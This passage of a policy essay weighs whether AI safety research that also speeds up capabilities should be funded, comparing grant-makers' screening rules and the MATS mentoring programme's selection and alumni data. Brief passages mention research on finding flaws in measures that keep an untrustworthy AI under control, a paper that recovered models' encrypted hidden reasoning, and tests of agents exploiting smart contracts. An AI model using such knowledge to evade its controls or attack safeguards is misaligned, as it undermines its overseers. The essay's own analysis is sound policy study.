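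Every bar rejects some projects worth funding, and a stricter bar rejects more. If, in the case of the invented project, one month of capabilities progress does as much harm as losing one month of safety progress, then rejecting the project avoids 0.075 safety months of harm but gives up 0.2 months of benefit, for a net loss of 0.125 months. A funder who turned down 40 such projects would set safety research back by five months, and nobody would notice because rejected projects produce no results.

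Some projects are lost before a funder sees them, because researchers abandon ideas on their own. Fear of doing harm can paralyse newcomers. One described being torn between thinking that a beginner's work would have no impact and thinking that it might make some terrible outcome more likely if somebody built it. The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has counted the lost projects. Established groups also hold back. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal by default, and quotes a later admission of having been "overly cautious".

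Voluntary caution also restrains the wrong people. A researcher who worries a lot about side effects will drop a borderline project, while an optimist will carry on with a worse one. Advice to be more careful may therefore mostly stop work by people who were already careful. Steiner suggests giving different advice to different audiences. Machine-learning researchers who heard about alignment two months ago need to learn when to be cautious, whereas readers of AI safety forums more often need to hear when dual-use work is worth doing.

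Christiano pointed out that a team which declines to build bigger models can do the postponed safety work later, once others have built those models. But a team that avoids every topic with a capability gain never does the work, so some fairly easy safety improvements would be missing when they were needed.

### Whether short timelines raise or lower the bar

If powerful AI is close, a month of acceleration uses up a larger share of the remaining time (8% of one year, compared with 1.7% of five years). *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* (2026) makes this argument against increasingly popular projects that try to make AI systems better at skills safety research needs, such as philosophical reasoning, before the systems become much better at everything else. One such project is the 2025 *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*,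 a collection for testing and improving how models reason about questions with no agreed method for answering them.

The 2026 post objects that these skills are also bottlenecks for capabilities research, so improving them would bring powerful AI sooner. Some safety work cannot be sped up to match, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique and developing ways to verify how countries use their computing power. Smarter AI assistants would help a company's engineers far more than they would help someone trying to get a bill through Congress. The post's example of an unexpected side effect is the instruction to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model but helped to inspire today's reasoning models.

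A commenter who works on such projects replied that companies already spend so much on general abilities that outsiders can add very little, but that narrow skills are different. In the commenter's view, a speaker of a rare language could greatly improve a model's command of it without making the model better at mathematics, and moral philosophy may be similar. The post had argued that people cannot consistently call this research easy and also say that the easy capability gains are all gone. The rare-language example answers this argument if the skill really is narrow. Whether philosophy is also narrow is an open question, which a team could test by training a model on philosophy and measuring its performance at AI research.

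The same commenter raised a more serious worry about abilities that would help an AI take power but have little commercial use, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to keep an untrustworthy AI under control. Companies are not trying to develop these abilities, so a safety project that did would have a large counterfactual effect. A threshold bar that excuses small projects on the ground that companies are doing far more would be badly wrong in such a case.

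There are also arguments for accepting more capability gain when time is short. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe one such argument before opposing it. It holds that alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may soon need them as colleagues. Slowing AI down would then slow alignment down too, and gaining a month of capabilities progress would do less harm than losing a month of safety progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed, since speed leaves less room for caution. However, they are arguing against a national race, which is very different from a safety project that modestly advances capabilities.

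In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability, but it also keeps the world exposed for longer at each level. In the main scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a company instead takes computing power from its customers and spends it on safety early, the chance falls to 51% without any delay. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research was less than one percentage point better. The inputs are assumptions, and a larger sacrifice by customers makes slowing research more attractive. Still, the scenario gives a reason not to put too much weight on speeding up capabilities by a month when the safety work is good and comes early.

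Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the division of computing power before knowing how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capabilities. In that case, learning how much it advances them becomes much more useful.

Short timelines therefore justify accepting less capability gain from some projects and more from others, depending largely on when the safety benefit arrives. In an 18-month scenario, a project that needs two years to produce a usable safeguard will finish too late to help, while any capability gain along the way may spread within months. A project that could protect models already in use by next spring deserves more tolerance for its capability gains than it would have in 2023.

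## How funders screen research proposals

Seven recent funding calls differ widely in their published rules on research that could advance capabilities. Two exclude some capabilities work. In one, the funder weighed the risk once for the whole call, and in another, the funder leaves the judgment to its staff. The other three do not mention capability side effects. None of the seven scores proposals on how much they would advance capabilities.

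### The NSF exclusion

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, offered $20 million over two years through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) for work on machine-learning systems that researchers can show, with high confidence, to be safe. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy. NSF ruled out proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", and gave accuracy on ordinary tasks as an example of such a metric. A team could not, for instance, propose a more accurate classifier for medical scans and argue that fewer mistakes would mean fewer injured patients.

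*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post that announced the programme to safety researchers, described research with high capabilities externalities as "explicitly out of scope". A commenter objected that the rule is much narrower. It concerns how a project improves safety, not the size of its side effects. A project could pass even if it improved a model's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. So could a project that produced an interpretability tool that turned out to be more useful to product teams than to safety teams, because neither project relies on a standard performance metric to make its case for safety.

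The commenter was right, and other parts of the call support this. NSF invited methods "for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Its reviewers scored each proposal on intellectual merit, benefits to society and four points specific to the programme, none of which concerned capability gains. NSF's standard list of benefits to society includes the economic competitiveness of the United States, so a reviewer could have counted a capability gain in a proposal's favour. The exclusion would probably not have stopped either RLHF or the research on induction heads, because neither based its safety case on standard metrics. It does serve the worthwhile but much smaller purpose of stopping applicants from presenting ordinary accuracy work as safety research.

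### Calls from 2025 and 2026

The strictest wording comes from a call for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents run by different people and companies interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call in June, with up to $10 million from a group that includes the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the charity Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work "aimed primarily at increasing the individual or collective capabilities of AI agents" without a clear safety motivation. The exclusion also covers work on agents' general ability to cooperate, presumably because agents that cooperate well can also collude well.

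Almost any applicant can supply a safety motivation, so the funders added a second condition. A project whose main contribution is better performance on some task is out of scope "regardless of framing" if its safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc". This is a clear improvement on the NSF wording, but it still covers only the main contribution. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for the call, stresses the need for realistic test environments where agents work over long periods with tools and memory. Building one to study collusion counts as safety research under these rules. A company could later use the same environment to train more capable agents by reinforcement learning, and the exclusion gives reviewers no reason to consider that use.

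Reviewers for this call also assess "philanthropic fit". Under the selection guidelines in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, they ask whether companies are unlikely to solve the problem because of a failure in markets, coordination or incentives. This helps them estimate how much of the safety benefit would not happen without the funding. It is less useful for judging side effects, because research on a safety problem that no company would pay to solve can still have a profitable by-product.

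Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has no general rule of this kind in its main call for technical safety research. That call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. Its detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets related conditions in two of them. Research on jailbreaks had to concern cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal, because the funder expected incompetent failures to disappear as companies made their models "more generally capable". Research on getting models to do more of their reasoning in readable text had to go beyond what companies already had reason to do.

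In other areas, the funder welcomes capability gains. One of its favourite topics is using a model's internals for practical purposes, such as getting the best possible performance out of a model during a capability test. According to its guide, strong methods could amount to "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation", for example by removing parts of the model that only add noise. This work has a good safety rationale, because testers who underestimate a model may approve a dangerous one, but a company could use the same methods to improve its products. The funder also cites the induction-heads paper as an example of what researchers can learn from small, simplified models, which would have encouraged applicants proposing similar work. Staff could still raise concerns about side effects, since the funder planned to discuss its main worries further before making larger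 grants.

The same organisation, Coefficient Giving, took another approach in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. Its staff considered whether the projects might speed up capabilities, perhaps by generating useful training data or giving developers another benchmark to compete on. They concluded that "the net effect is more likely to be positive", because the sums were modest ($8–10 million in total), the projects would focus on particular uses of AI, and the tools should make models better calibrated and more transparent. They planned to assess each proposal mainly on its chance of success and its potential effect on important decisions. Judging the effect on capabilities once for the whole call saves effort and avoids inconsistent verdicts from different reviewers, but an average can hide the rare project with a large effect.

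The criteria for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project do not mention capability effects. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and the quality of the team and its budget. Applicants have to consider risks, but only as part of showing that the project is feasible. The first-stage form, set out in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, has no question about capabilities either.

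One of the winning projects might well have prompted such a question. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes work at Stanford on a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. The team wants to make the outcome of training easier to predict, and eventually to steer models towards aligned behaviour. It will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks "can speed up convergence and improve performance", which would also be useful to companies that train large models. The grant may still be a good one, and the reviewers may have discussed this point, but the published criteria did not require them to.

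Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda for a separate call, excludes product engineering for immediate use and general capability tests with no clear link to safety. Both exclusions concern a project's subject, not its side effects. One of the agenda's research questions is about capability effects: whether richer internal models of the world make AI systems more robust or mainly help them "route around constraints". A grant could fund work on this question, but the answer plays no part in selecting proposals.

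The AI company Thinking Machines also leaves capability effects out of its criteria. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists relevance, feasibility, simplicity and generality, and, for proposed tests, whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Preferring simple and general methods makes sense because other developers are more likely to adopt them, but any capability gain from such a method will spread just as easily.

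| Call | Wording or criteria that matter most | Treatment of capability effects |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | No safety gains "primarily as a downstream effect" of better standard metrics | Exclusion, narrow |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | No work "aimed primarily" at agents' capabilities | Exclusion, broader |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | "Beyond the commercial frontier", in one area | Reviewer's judgement, with conditions in two areas |
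| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning | "Net effect is more likely to be positive" | Funder's judgement, made once for the whole call |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project, 2025 | Relevant, feasible, innovative, actionable, able to deliver | Absent |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | No "near-term product engineering" | Absent for side effects |
| Thinking Machines | Relevance, feasibility, valid measurement, simplicity and generality | Absent |

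### One proposal under two sets of rules

Suppose a team plans to make a model's reasoning more reliable by training the model to check each written step against the earlier ones and to go back when a step does not follow. It expects the error rate on a standard set of reasoning problems to fall from 20% to 12%. It argues that officials who consult the model before important decisions will then be misled less often.

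This proposal is out of scope under the NSF rule. Its only safety benefit is that the model gives fewer wrong answers, which the team measures by accuracy on standard problems.

The proposal has a reasonable chance under Coefficient Giving's rules for the forecasting and reasoning call. The funder asked for techniques that make models reason more consistently, and the team has explained how its method would affect important decisions. The expected drop in errors also counts in its favour. The hardest part for the team would be showing that its work adds something AI companies will not provide anyway, since they already have strong reasons to fix obvious mistakes. Reviewers would have little reason to discuss the capability gain, because the funder settled that question before anyone applied.

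The team could also rewrite the proposal for NSF so that its main aim is to detect when the model's reasoning breaks down under unfamiliar conditions. The team would add an experiment on this and move the drop from 20% to 12% into a paragraph on further results. NSF explicitly wanted better ways to monitor systems for unexpected behaviour, so the exclusion would no longer clearly apply. The rewrite need not be dishonest, and the new experiment may be valuable, but the training method and its effect on capabilities would be the same.

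### Rewording and early judgements

Applicants have always adapted proposals to suit funders, and AI makes this very easy. The organisers of the multi-agent call allow applicants to draft proposals with AI. An applicant could give a chatbot the list of excluded topics and ask for a version that avoids them all. The phrase "regardless of framing" means that reviewers should look past such changes, but they have to do so using a document that the applicant wrote.

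Funders sometimes help applicants rewrite their proposals. UK AISI gave each shortlisted team four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped improve the proposal. This probably led to better projects, and a panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. But after this help, a polished theory of change in the final version is weaker evidence of what the team originally wanted to do. Reviewers could compare it with the team's first submission. They could also give more weight to the planned experiments and the budget than to the stated motivation, and require teams to measure ordinary capability alongside safety, as in the trendline test.

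Even an honest proposal may not contain the information that reviewers need. Open Philanthropy's application process began with a 300-word statement, and AISI's with up to 500 words on the problem and its solution. At that length, reviewers mostly judge the topic, but the side effects depend on what the team finds. Nobody will know whether the Stanford optimiser trains models faster until the team has tried it. Expertise also limits screening. Open Philanthropy admitted that in three of its 21 areas it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". Staff who cannot tell whether a proposal is useful for safety are unlikely to predict what capabilities researchers will do with the results.

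### Changes after the award

Most funders keep some control once a project has started. NSF requires annual reports on multi-year grants. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones. According to Cooperative AI Foundation guidelines, Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts, and later gifts depend partly on progress towards the proposal's goals.

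These arrangements are good at catching teams that do too little or abandon their plan, but much worse at catching a team that does what it promised and also discovers a way to train models more cheaply. That team has met its milestones and will normally receive its next payment. None of the published reporting rules requires teams to report capability effects, although a funder could add one question to the annual report: "Has the project found anything that would make AI systems more capable, and who knows about it?" The funder would get the answer while it could still influence the next stage. It may have little influence over the results themselves, because Schmidt Sciences, for example, typically leaves all intellectual property with the researchers.

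### AI companies as funders

Several of these funders build AI systems or belong to groups that include AI developers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back it. Google DeepMind co-funds the multi-agent call, and Thinking Machines runs its own programme. A company may worry less about a capability gain that it could use itself. It may also learn of the result early. Thinking Machines, for example, gives researchers access to its models and holds regular check-ins with them.

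The published rules do not show that companies are more lenient. Google DeepMind helped to fund the call with the strictest wording, while the criteria of the government-run Alignment Project do not mention the subject. Seven calls are too few to establish a pattern. Company researchers have one advantage as reviewers, because they know whether a supposedly new capability result is already common knowledge in the industry.

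A bigger concern is that outsiders cannot see how much influence the companies have. In the Alignment Project, UK AISI lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, which need not match the five that AISI published. UK AISI guidance also offers venture capital for commercial alignment products, which gives some applicants a reason to care how well their method sells. NSF gave its partners less say. Open Philanthropy could observe the reviews but not decide on awards, and its employees could not take part in any proposal. A group that includes AI companies could adopt the same rule, though it would lose the companies' technical judgement.

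### Missing figures on rejections

None of these funders has published how many proposals it rejected because of their effect on capabilities. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, but UK AISI gave no breakdown of the reasons for rejection. NSF announced $10.9 million in first-year awards, which went to 11 projects according to the GRASP Laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, whose members won two. Those figures don't show how often NSF used its exclusion, and NSF sends reviews only to the applicants. Coefficient Giving did not plan to give feedback on most rejected proposals in its forecasting call, so some of those applicants may not know why they were rejected.

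Without such figures, nobody can estimate how often funders mistakenly reject good safety work or approve capabilities work. A low number of rejections would also be hard to interpret, because a clear exclusion may work mainly by discouraging people from applying. Funders could learn more by having two groups of reviewers assess the same proposals, asking only one group about capability effects, and counting how often their decisions differ.

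## Mentors and selection as a safeguard

A funder usually has to judge a project from a proposal written before there are any results. A training programme can rely instead on an experienced researcher who picks the newcomer, helps shape the research question, and sees the work often enough to notice if it drifts towards capabilities. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to write a rule that sorts every project in advance.

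Suppose a newcomer is building a detector that flags when a model is bluffing. Three weeks in, they find that training the model with the detector also raises the model's score on a reasoning benchmark, and they start planning experiments to raise it further. A funder might learn of this only from an annual report, but a mentor would probably hear of it within days and could ask how a higher score helps with detecting bluffing. This helps only if the mentor notices the drift towards capabilities, cares about it and has time to discuss it, and if the newcomer listens.

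### The MATS account of 2023

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is probably the largest programme built on this idea. It pairs people entering AI safety with senior researchers for a few months of full-time work. In 2023 MATS replied to critics who thought such programmes were growing the field too fast. One complaint was that the programmes draw talented people into AI who then advance capabilities. The reply describes several filters at different stages.

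The first is motivation. MATS wanted applicants who were driven by the wish to reduce global catastrophic risk from AI, so it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups and forums, and on two specialised job boards, where such people already were. For summer 2023 it also tried a Twitter post and a mention on a popular YouTube channel. It expected these to bring somewhat weaker applicants, but had not yet received many from those sources.

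The second filter is that someone who simply wanted to start a career in AI had easier and better-paid options than MATS. The program paid much less than its median participant could have earned in an industry internship, though substantially more than comparable academic salaries. Applicants also had to answer difficult questions about AI safety and know about as much as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

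Low pay may do little to screen out careerists. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who ran the winter 2023–24 round, write in their 2024 retrospective that they cut pay from $40 to $30 an hour to fund about 18 more places. Past participants would on average have accepted $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have come without pay. Some of them cited savings or a job to return to, so low pay partly selects for people who can afford it. It also deters careerists only while the programme's other rewards are small. A few months with a mentor from a leading AI company may be worth far more to an ambitious engineer than the lost wages.

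The third filter is selection by mentors. MATS chooses its mentors first and then admits participants to the mentors' specifications, because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Almost nobody takes part unless a mentor has asked for them. In winter 2023–24, MATS admitted 63 of 429 applicants (about 15%), and the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The organisers preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one, because mentors' time was so limited.

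Finally, each participant had to submit a research plan one month into the in-person phase. The plan set out a threat model (an account of how AI might cause the harm), a theory of change for the project, and a list of outputs with deadlines. This would help in the case of the bluffing detector, because the mentor could compare the new experiments with the plan and see that they no longer served it. A plan would be less useful against a side effect that was present from the start. For example, Paul Christiano could have written an excellent threat model and theory of change for RLHF in 2017, even though the method also advanced capabilities.

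The 2023 reply does not list capability gains among the things a plan had to cover, but they appear in the 2024 retrospective as part of what Rocket and colleagues call research taste. They define taste as good judgement about research direction and divide it into seven abilities, including choosing questions, deciding which assumptions to test, knowing when to abandon a line of work and "how to balance risks such as capabilities advancements". They presumably hope that participants will carry this judgement into later jobs, where no mentor is watching. Participants in that round thought their taste had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. This figure is self-reported and covers all seven abilities, so it is very weak evidence about the one that concerns capabilities.

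### The 5-to-10 estimate

No selection process will keep out everyone who later works on capabilities, so MATS also estimated how much harm such people would do. It judged that one additional median participant working on safety offsets the harm from 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. At that ratio, five alumni who turn to capabilities work would cancel out the contribution of between half a safety researcher and one. If a round of 60 produced five such alumni and the other 55 worked on safety, its net contribution would still equal that of at least 54 safety researchers. MATS thought it very unlikely that a round would produce even one to five alumni who work on capabilities.

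The ratio is so favourable that it almost settles the question by itself. At 5 to 1, the programme would do net harm only if more than 83% of its alumni went into capabilities, and at 10 to 1, only if more than 91% did. MATS justified the ratio in a parenthesis, saying that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety has more easy gains left, but it offered no data for either claim.

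The second reason is plausible, because safety is a much smaller field, with around 500 technical researchers by Rocket and colleagues' estimate. The first may well be true of the median capabilities researcher, but a programme that turns away most of its applicants and introduces the rest to staff at the leading companies is unlikely to produce median capabilities researchers. Suppose one alumnus joins a team that trains a company's largest models and advances capabilities as much as 20 median researchers would. On MATS's own ratio, that person would offset the work of two to four safety researchers. On the safety side too, Rocket and colleagues expect most of the programme's impact to come from a few exceptional participants. Comparing medians leaves out the people who probably account for most of the good and most of the harm.

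The estimate also leaves out what people would have done without the programme. MATS argued that most of its participants would have ended up in AI anyway, since the median participant was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. This reduces the harm that MATS can be blamed for, and may add to the good it does. When Rocket and colleagues asked what participants would otherwise have done that winter, 21% mentioned working at a technology company outside alignment, and one would have liked a job as a research engineer at an AI laboratory. If MATS turned some of these people towards safety, it reduced the number of capabilities researchers. But one respondent to a later MATS alumni survey would probably not have gone into technical research at all without the programme, and was less than 70% confident that this was a change for the better.

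### Size and selection in 2026

The programme has grown a great deal. MATS's current home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, reports 631 participants since late 2021. Participants now spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and more than 80% go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. This year MATS moved to three rounds annually and added tracks for biosecurity and for people founding new organisations. The stipend is $1,250 a week plus housing and meals, compared with $1,600 for a 40-hour week in summer 2023.

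According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Meanwhile, it began recruiting from outside the AI safety community, and by its *Summer 2025* round applicants needed no previous experience of AI safety. This brings in able people whom the older recruitment would have missed, but it weakens a filter that MATS relied on in 2023, so the programme depends more on finding out what applicants want.

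An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, dated May 2026, describes how the programme tried to do this for summer 2026. Nobody has publicly confirmed where the analysis comes from, but it seems to draw on the programme's own records. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened the first forms and scored the applications that passed. About 600 went forward to the mentors, who made about 120 offers.

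In the test of motivation, applicants ranked the risks from AI and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of the same analysis, compares these scores with whether applicants ended up on a mentor's list. In the bottom fifth of scores, 3.8% of applicants did, compared with 15.1% in the top fifth. A randomly chosen applicant on a mentor's list had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant on none about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The same comparison using the number of safety courses and programmes each applicant had taken part in gave 52.5%, little better than chance.

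People with high scores were more likely to get in, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they are less likely to work on capabilities afterwards, which is what matters here. The test also measures agreement with the programme's own view of the risks, and a careful reader of AI safety forums could learn the expected order in an afternoon without caring about the risks. The analysis mentions a memo in favour of filtering fellows more aggressively on their commitment to safety, but doing so with this test might mostly select people who know the right answers.

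Mentors' assessments have a similar weakness. They rate each fellow (as MATS now calls its participants) on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and "mission alignment", meaning commitment to the programme's aims. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that fellows rated highly on one of these tend to be rated highly on the others, with a single factor accounting for 60–69% of the variation in each of four rounds. It calls this a halo effect, though committed people may simply work harder and learn more. But if mentors tend to assume that able fellows share their aims, they are least likely to worry about the fellows who could do the most for capabilities.

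Applications also predict mentors' ratings poorly. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three rounds, each with fewer than 70 fellows. Much depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get along. That is a reason to watch people work before relying on them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, does this in his part of the programme. For winter 2023–24 he took 30 people through a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, and kept 10 of them.

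### Where the alumni go

Few MATS alumni seem to work on capabilities, though the figures differ. In the programme's 2024 survey of alumni of the first four rounds, 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities.

That 1.4% is one person out of 72. In a correction, MATS lists three alumni who chose the capabilities category, two of whom had answered too late to be in the statistics. Including both would raise the share to about 4%. Two of the three were helping to build some of the most capable models in the world by working on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them in combination with alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety, so may not belong in the category.

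Non-response is a bigger problem. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which leaves about 85 who did not reply, and people who have moved to capabilities teams have less reason than most to fill in a survey from a safety programme. If one in ten of the 85 had moved to one, the true share of alumni on capabilities teams would be about 6%. That is still a small loss on the 5-to-10 estimate, but it looks more serious if most of the people who moved work on the largest models.

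A later figure suggests that a larger share of alumni work on capabilities. Someone from MATS wrote in a forum discussion that the programme's longitudinal career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role, compared with about 35 to one among people with jobs or internships in the 2024 survey. Even at eight to one, the 5-to-10 estimate would leave a large net gain, because the one person in capabilities would cancel at most a fifth of one safety researcher's contribution.

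The MATS home page now reports that 75% of alumni work in alignment, transparency and security. An earlier version, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, listed 527 participants and gave the figure as 80%. An announcement from MATS explains that the 80% applied to alumni who had finished before 2025, so the lower figure may reflect recent graduates who are still looking for work rather than more people leaving the field. The home page does not break down the remaining quarter, which could include doctoral students, the unemployed and capabilities researchers.

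The employers range from small safety charities to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Most participants who stayed on for the extension in spring 2024 hoped for a job at one of the large companies, but by that December MATS had found no clear case of anyone who had planned such a move and made it. A commenter on the MATS retrospective for winter 2023–24 wondered whether the choice of mentors was producing a disproportionate number of participants who wanted to join the companies that build the largest models.

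A job title at such a company shows little about how much the work contributes to safety and how much to capabilities. Work on RLHF, reward models or critics for scalable oversight would count as alignment in any of these surveys. People also change teams and take what they have learnt with them. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30) as benefits. Both are as useful for getting a pretraining job as for getting a safety job.

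### Mentors' judgement and mentors' employers

Mentors can only stop work they see as a problem, and experienced safety researchers disagree about which work that is. Hendrycks would have turned down an RLHF project that Christiano would have welcomed. If both were mentors, whether such a project went ahead would depend on which of them the newcomer happened to work with.

MATS makes such disagreement more likely by seeking a diverse portfolio of research bets, in case some approaches fail. For winter 2024–25, it chose its additional mentors partly for the diversity they would bring. Rocket and colleagues list six questions that the organisers ask about a potential mentor. The first is how much they expect the person's research to reduce catastrophic risk, and others concern experience, the opinion of trusted experts and what the person would do without MATS. A large capabilities externality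 could count against a candidate under the first question, but none of the six mentions it.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* in January, the interviewer asked Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with Christian Smith, how he takes dual use into account when deciding which research and mentors to support. Kidd began by saying that "all safety work is capabilities work". He could imagine avoiding any effect on capabilities only in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and completely loyal staff. He was evenly split on RLHF, and thought that somebody else would have developed it before long. He also called the current race between companies reckless and wanted governments to slow it down. His position is coherent and close to Christiano's, and it amounts to the net-benefit standard. A funder who supports MATS because they believe its mentors apply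 a strict bar would be mistaken.

Mentors also have their own interests. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its mentors' employers, along with Goodfire, which sells interpretability as a way to make models more capable. A researcher at one of these companies may think a capability gain harmless because colleagues found it a year ago, and may well be right. But the researcher may also be used to gains that would alarm an outsider, and treating those gains as a reason to stop would mean criticising the employer's business. The newcomer is in a weak position to object, because mentors write references and several former participants now work at the same companies as their mentors. In the 2025 survey, 21 respondents named references as a benefit of the programme.

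Mentors can also have a less obvious conflict of interest, unrelated to their employers, because they often put participants to work on the mentors' own research. In winter 2023–24, progress on their own projects was one of the benefits mentors most commonly reported. The person who is supposed to notice that a project has drifted may therefore be the one who most wants it to succeed. MATS does take some conflicts seriously. It asked a mentor who was friends with an applicant to use a formal scoring procedure, which the mentor found a nuisance. For projects, MATS could similarly have a second mentor, from a different employer, check each research plan for possible capability gains.

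This would take time that mentors say they don't have. That winter, 95% of them expected that taking on one more person would slow their own work, and alumni in the 2024 survey got the least from mentors who were very busy or inexperienced. There were about three participants per mentor then, but the ratio has since improved, and the unsigned analysis lists roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each round. Every fellow now also has a research manager, who helps define the project and keep it moving. A manager may be the first to notice that a fellow has changed direction, but won't always know the subject well enough to tell why it matters.

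Mentors do let through research that could help people build more capable systems. An August 2026 paper featured on the MATS home page shows how to recover the hidden reasoning of commercial models. Companies encrypt this reasoning partly to stop competitors from distilling it, which means using it to train a cheaper model. The researchers got around the encryption at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also decoded logs that developers had published and found passwords and personal details in the encrypted blocks. They disclosed the flaw responsibly and proposed fixes. Exposing it was probably right, but a mentored safety project still produced a temporary method for copying the strongest models.

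### Comparable programmes

Other programmes combine selection and mentoring in different proportions. MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp that the safety organisation Redwood Research used to run, did not require the background knowledge that MATS required in 2023. It taught engineering skills, which transfer easily to other work, so its selection appeared weaker and its training riskier. But it also led some people directly into safety. Max Nadeau, for instance, went from assisting at the bootcamp to an internship at Redwood, and now helps award grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving.

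Anthropic's fellowship, which produced the circuit-tracing library, is closer to MATS, and the two have shared projects. In one shared project, from December 2025, fellows built a test from 405 blockchain contracts that thieves had exploited and measured how well AI agents could exploit them. On the contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended, the agents' attacks would have taken $4.6 million. The fellows presented this as a reason to use AI for defence. A rule against advancing capabilities helps little with a project like this, but an experienced mentor can at least decide which details the team needs and which would mainly help a thief.

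SPAR, another mentoring programme, is fully remote, so people who cannot move to Berkeley or London can take part. But a remote mentor depends more on what the newcomer chooses to report. In the bluffing detector example, the benchmark result might not come up in a short weekly call, whereas someone in the same office would probably overhear it.

### Too much deference and too little

The critics of 2023 also feared that newcomers would adopt their mentors' opinions without examining them. MATS answered with the slogan "download but don't defer", meaning that participants should learn in detail how their mentor thinks about the field and then make up their own minds. To encourage this, MATS made participants responsible for their own projects, and they spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. MATS also invited seminar speakers who disagreed, and mixed people from different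 research groups in housing and discussions. It hired support staff who had no part in evaluating participants, so that people could raise problems they would not take to a mentor.

Several participants changed mentors when their interests diverged. This is healthy for research in general, but it leaves a gap in mentorship as a safeguard against capability gains, because a participant whose mentor objects to a project can look for another who does not.

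Too little deference is also a risk, and MATS's critics complained about naive newcomers as well as overly deferential ones. People who learn mainly from other beginners will repeat old mistakes, and in this area the mistakes are hard to recognize for the people making them. Someone with two months' experience, for example, has probably never heard how induction heads led to H3 and Mamba. For such a person, the safeguard works mostly because they defer to a well-informed mentor. MATS recommends more time with other beginners as a cure for deference, but that would make the naivety worse.

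How much a newcomer should defer to a mentor probably depends on what is at stake. A newcomer who doubts that a mentor's whole research programme will ever reduce risk should say so, because fresh criticism is useful and does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. But if the mentor thinks a result could speed up capabilities and the newcomer disagrees, it is safer to hold the result back until they have talked it through, since they can't undo a release. Likewise, a participant who sees a capability risk that the mentor dismisses should be able to take it to somebody else, such as MATS's support staff.

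Deference matters beyond individual projects because the programme is large compared with its field. Rocket and colleagues worried that, with some 60 participants in a field of about 500, too many mentors of one kind could accidentally steer the whole field. In that round, 52% of the final presentations were on interpretability, and the organisers planned to reduce its share. If most interpretability mentors had underestimated the chance that their work would help capabilities researchers, dozens of newcomers would have learnt to underestimate it too.

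### Evidence that mentoring changes the balance

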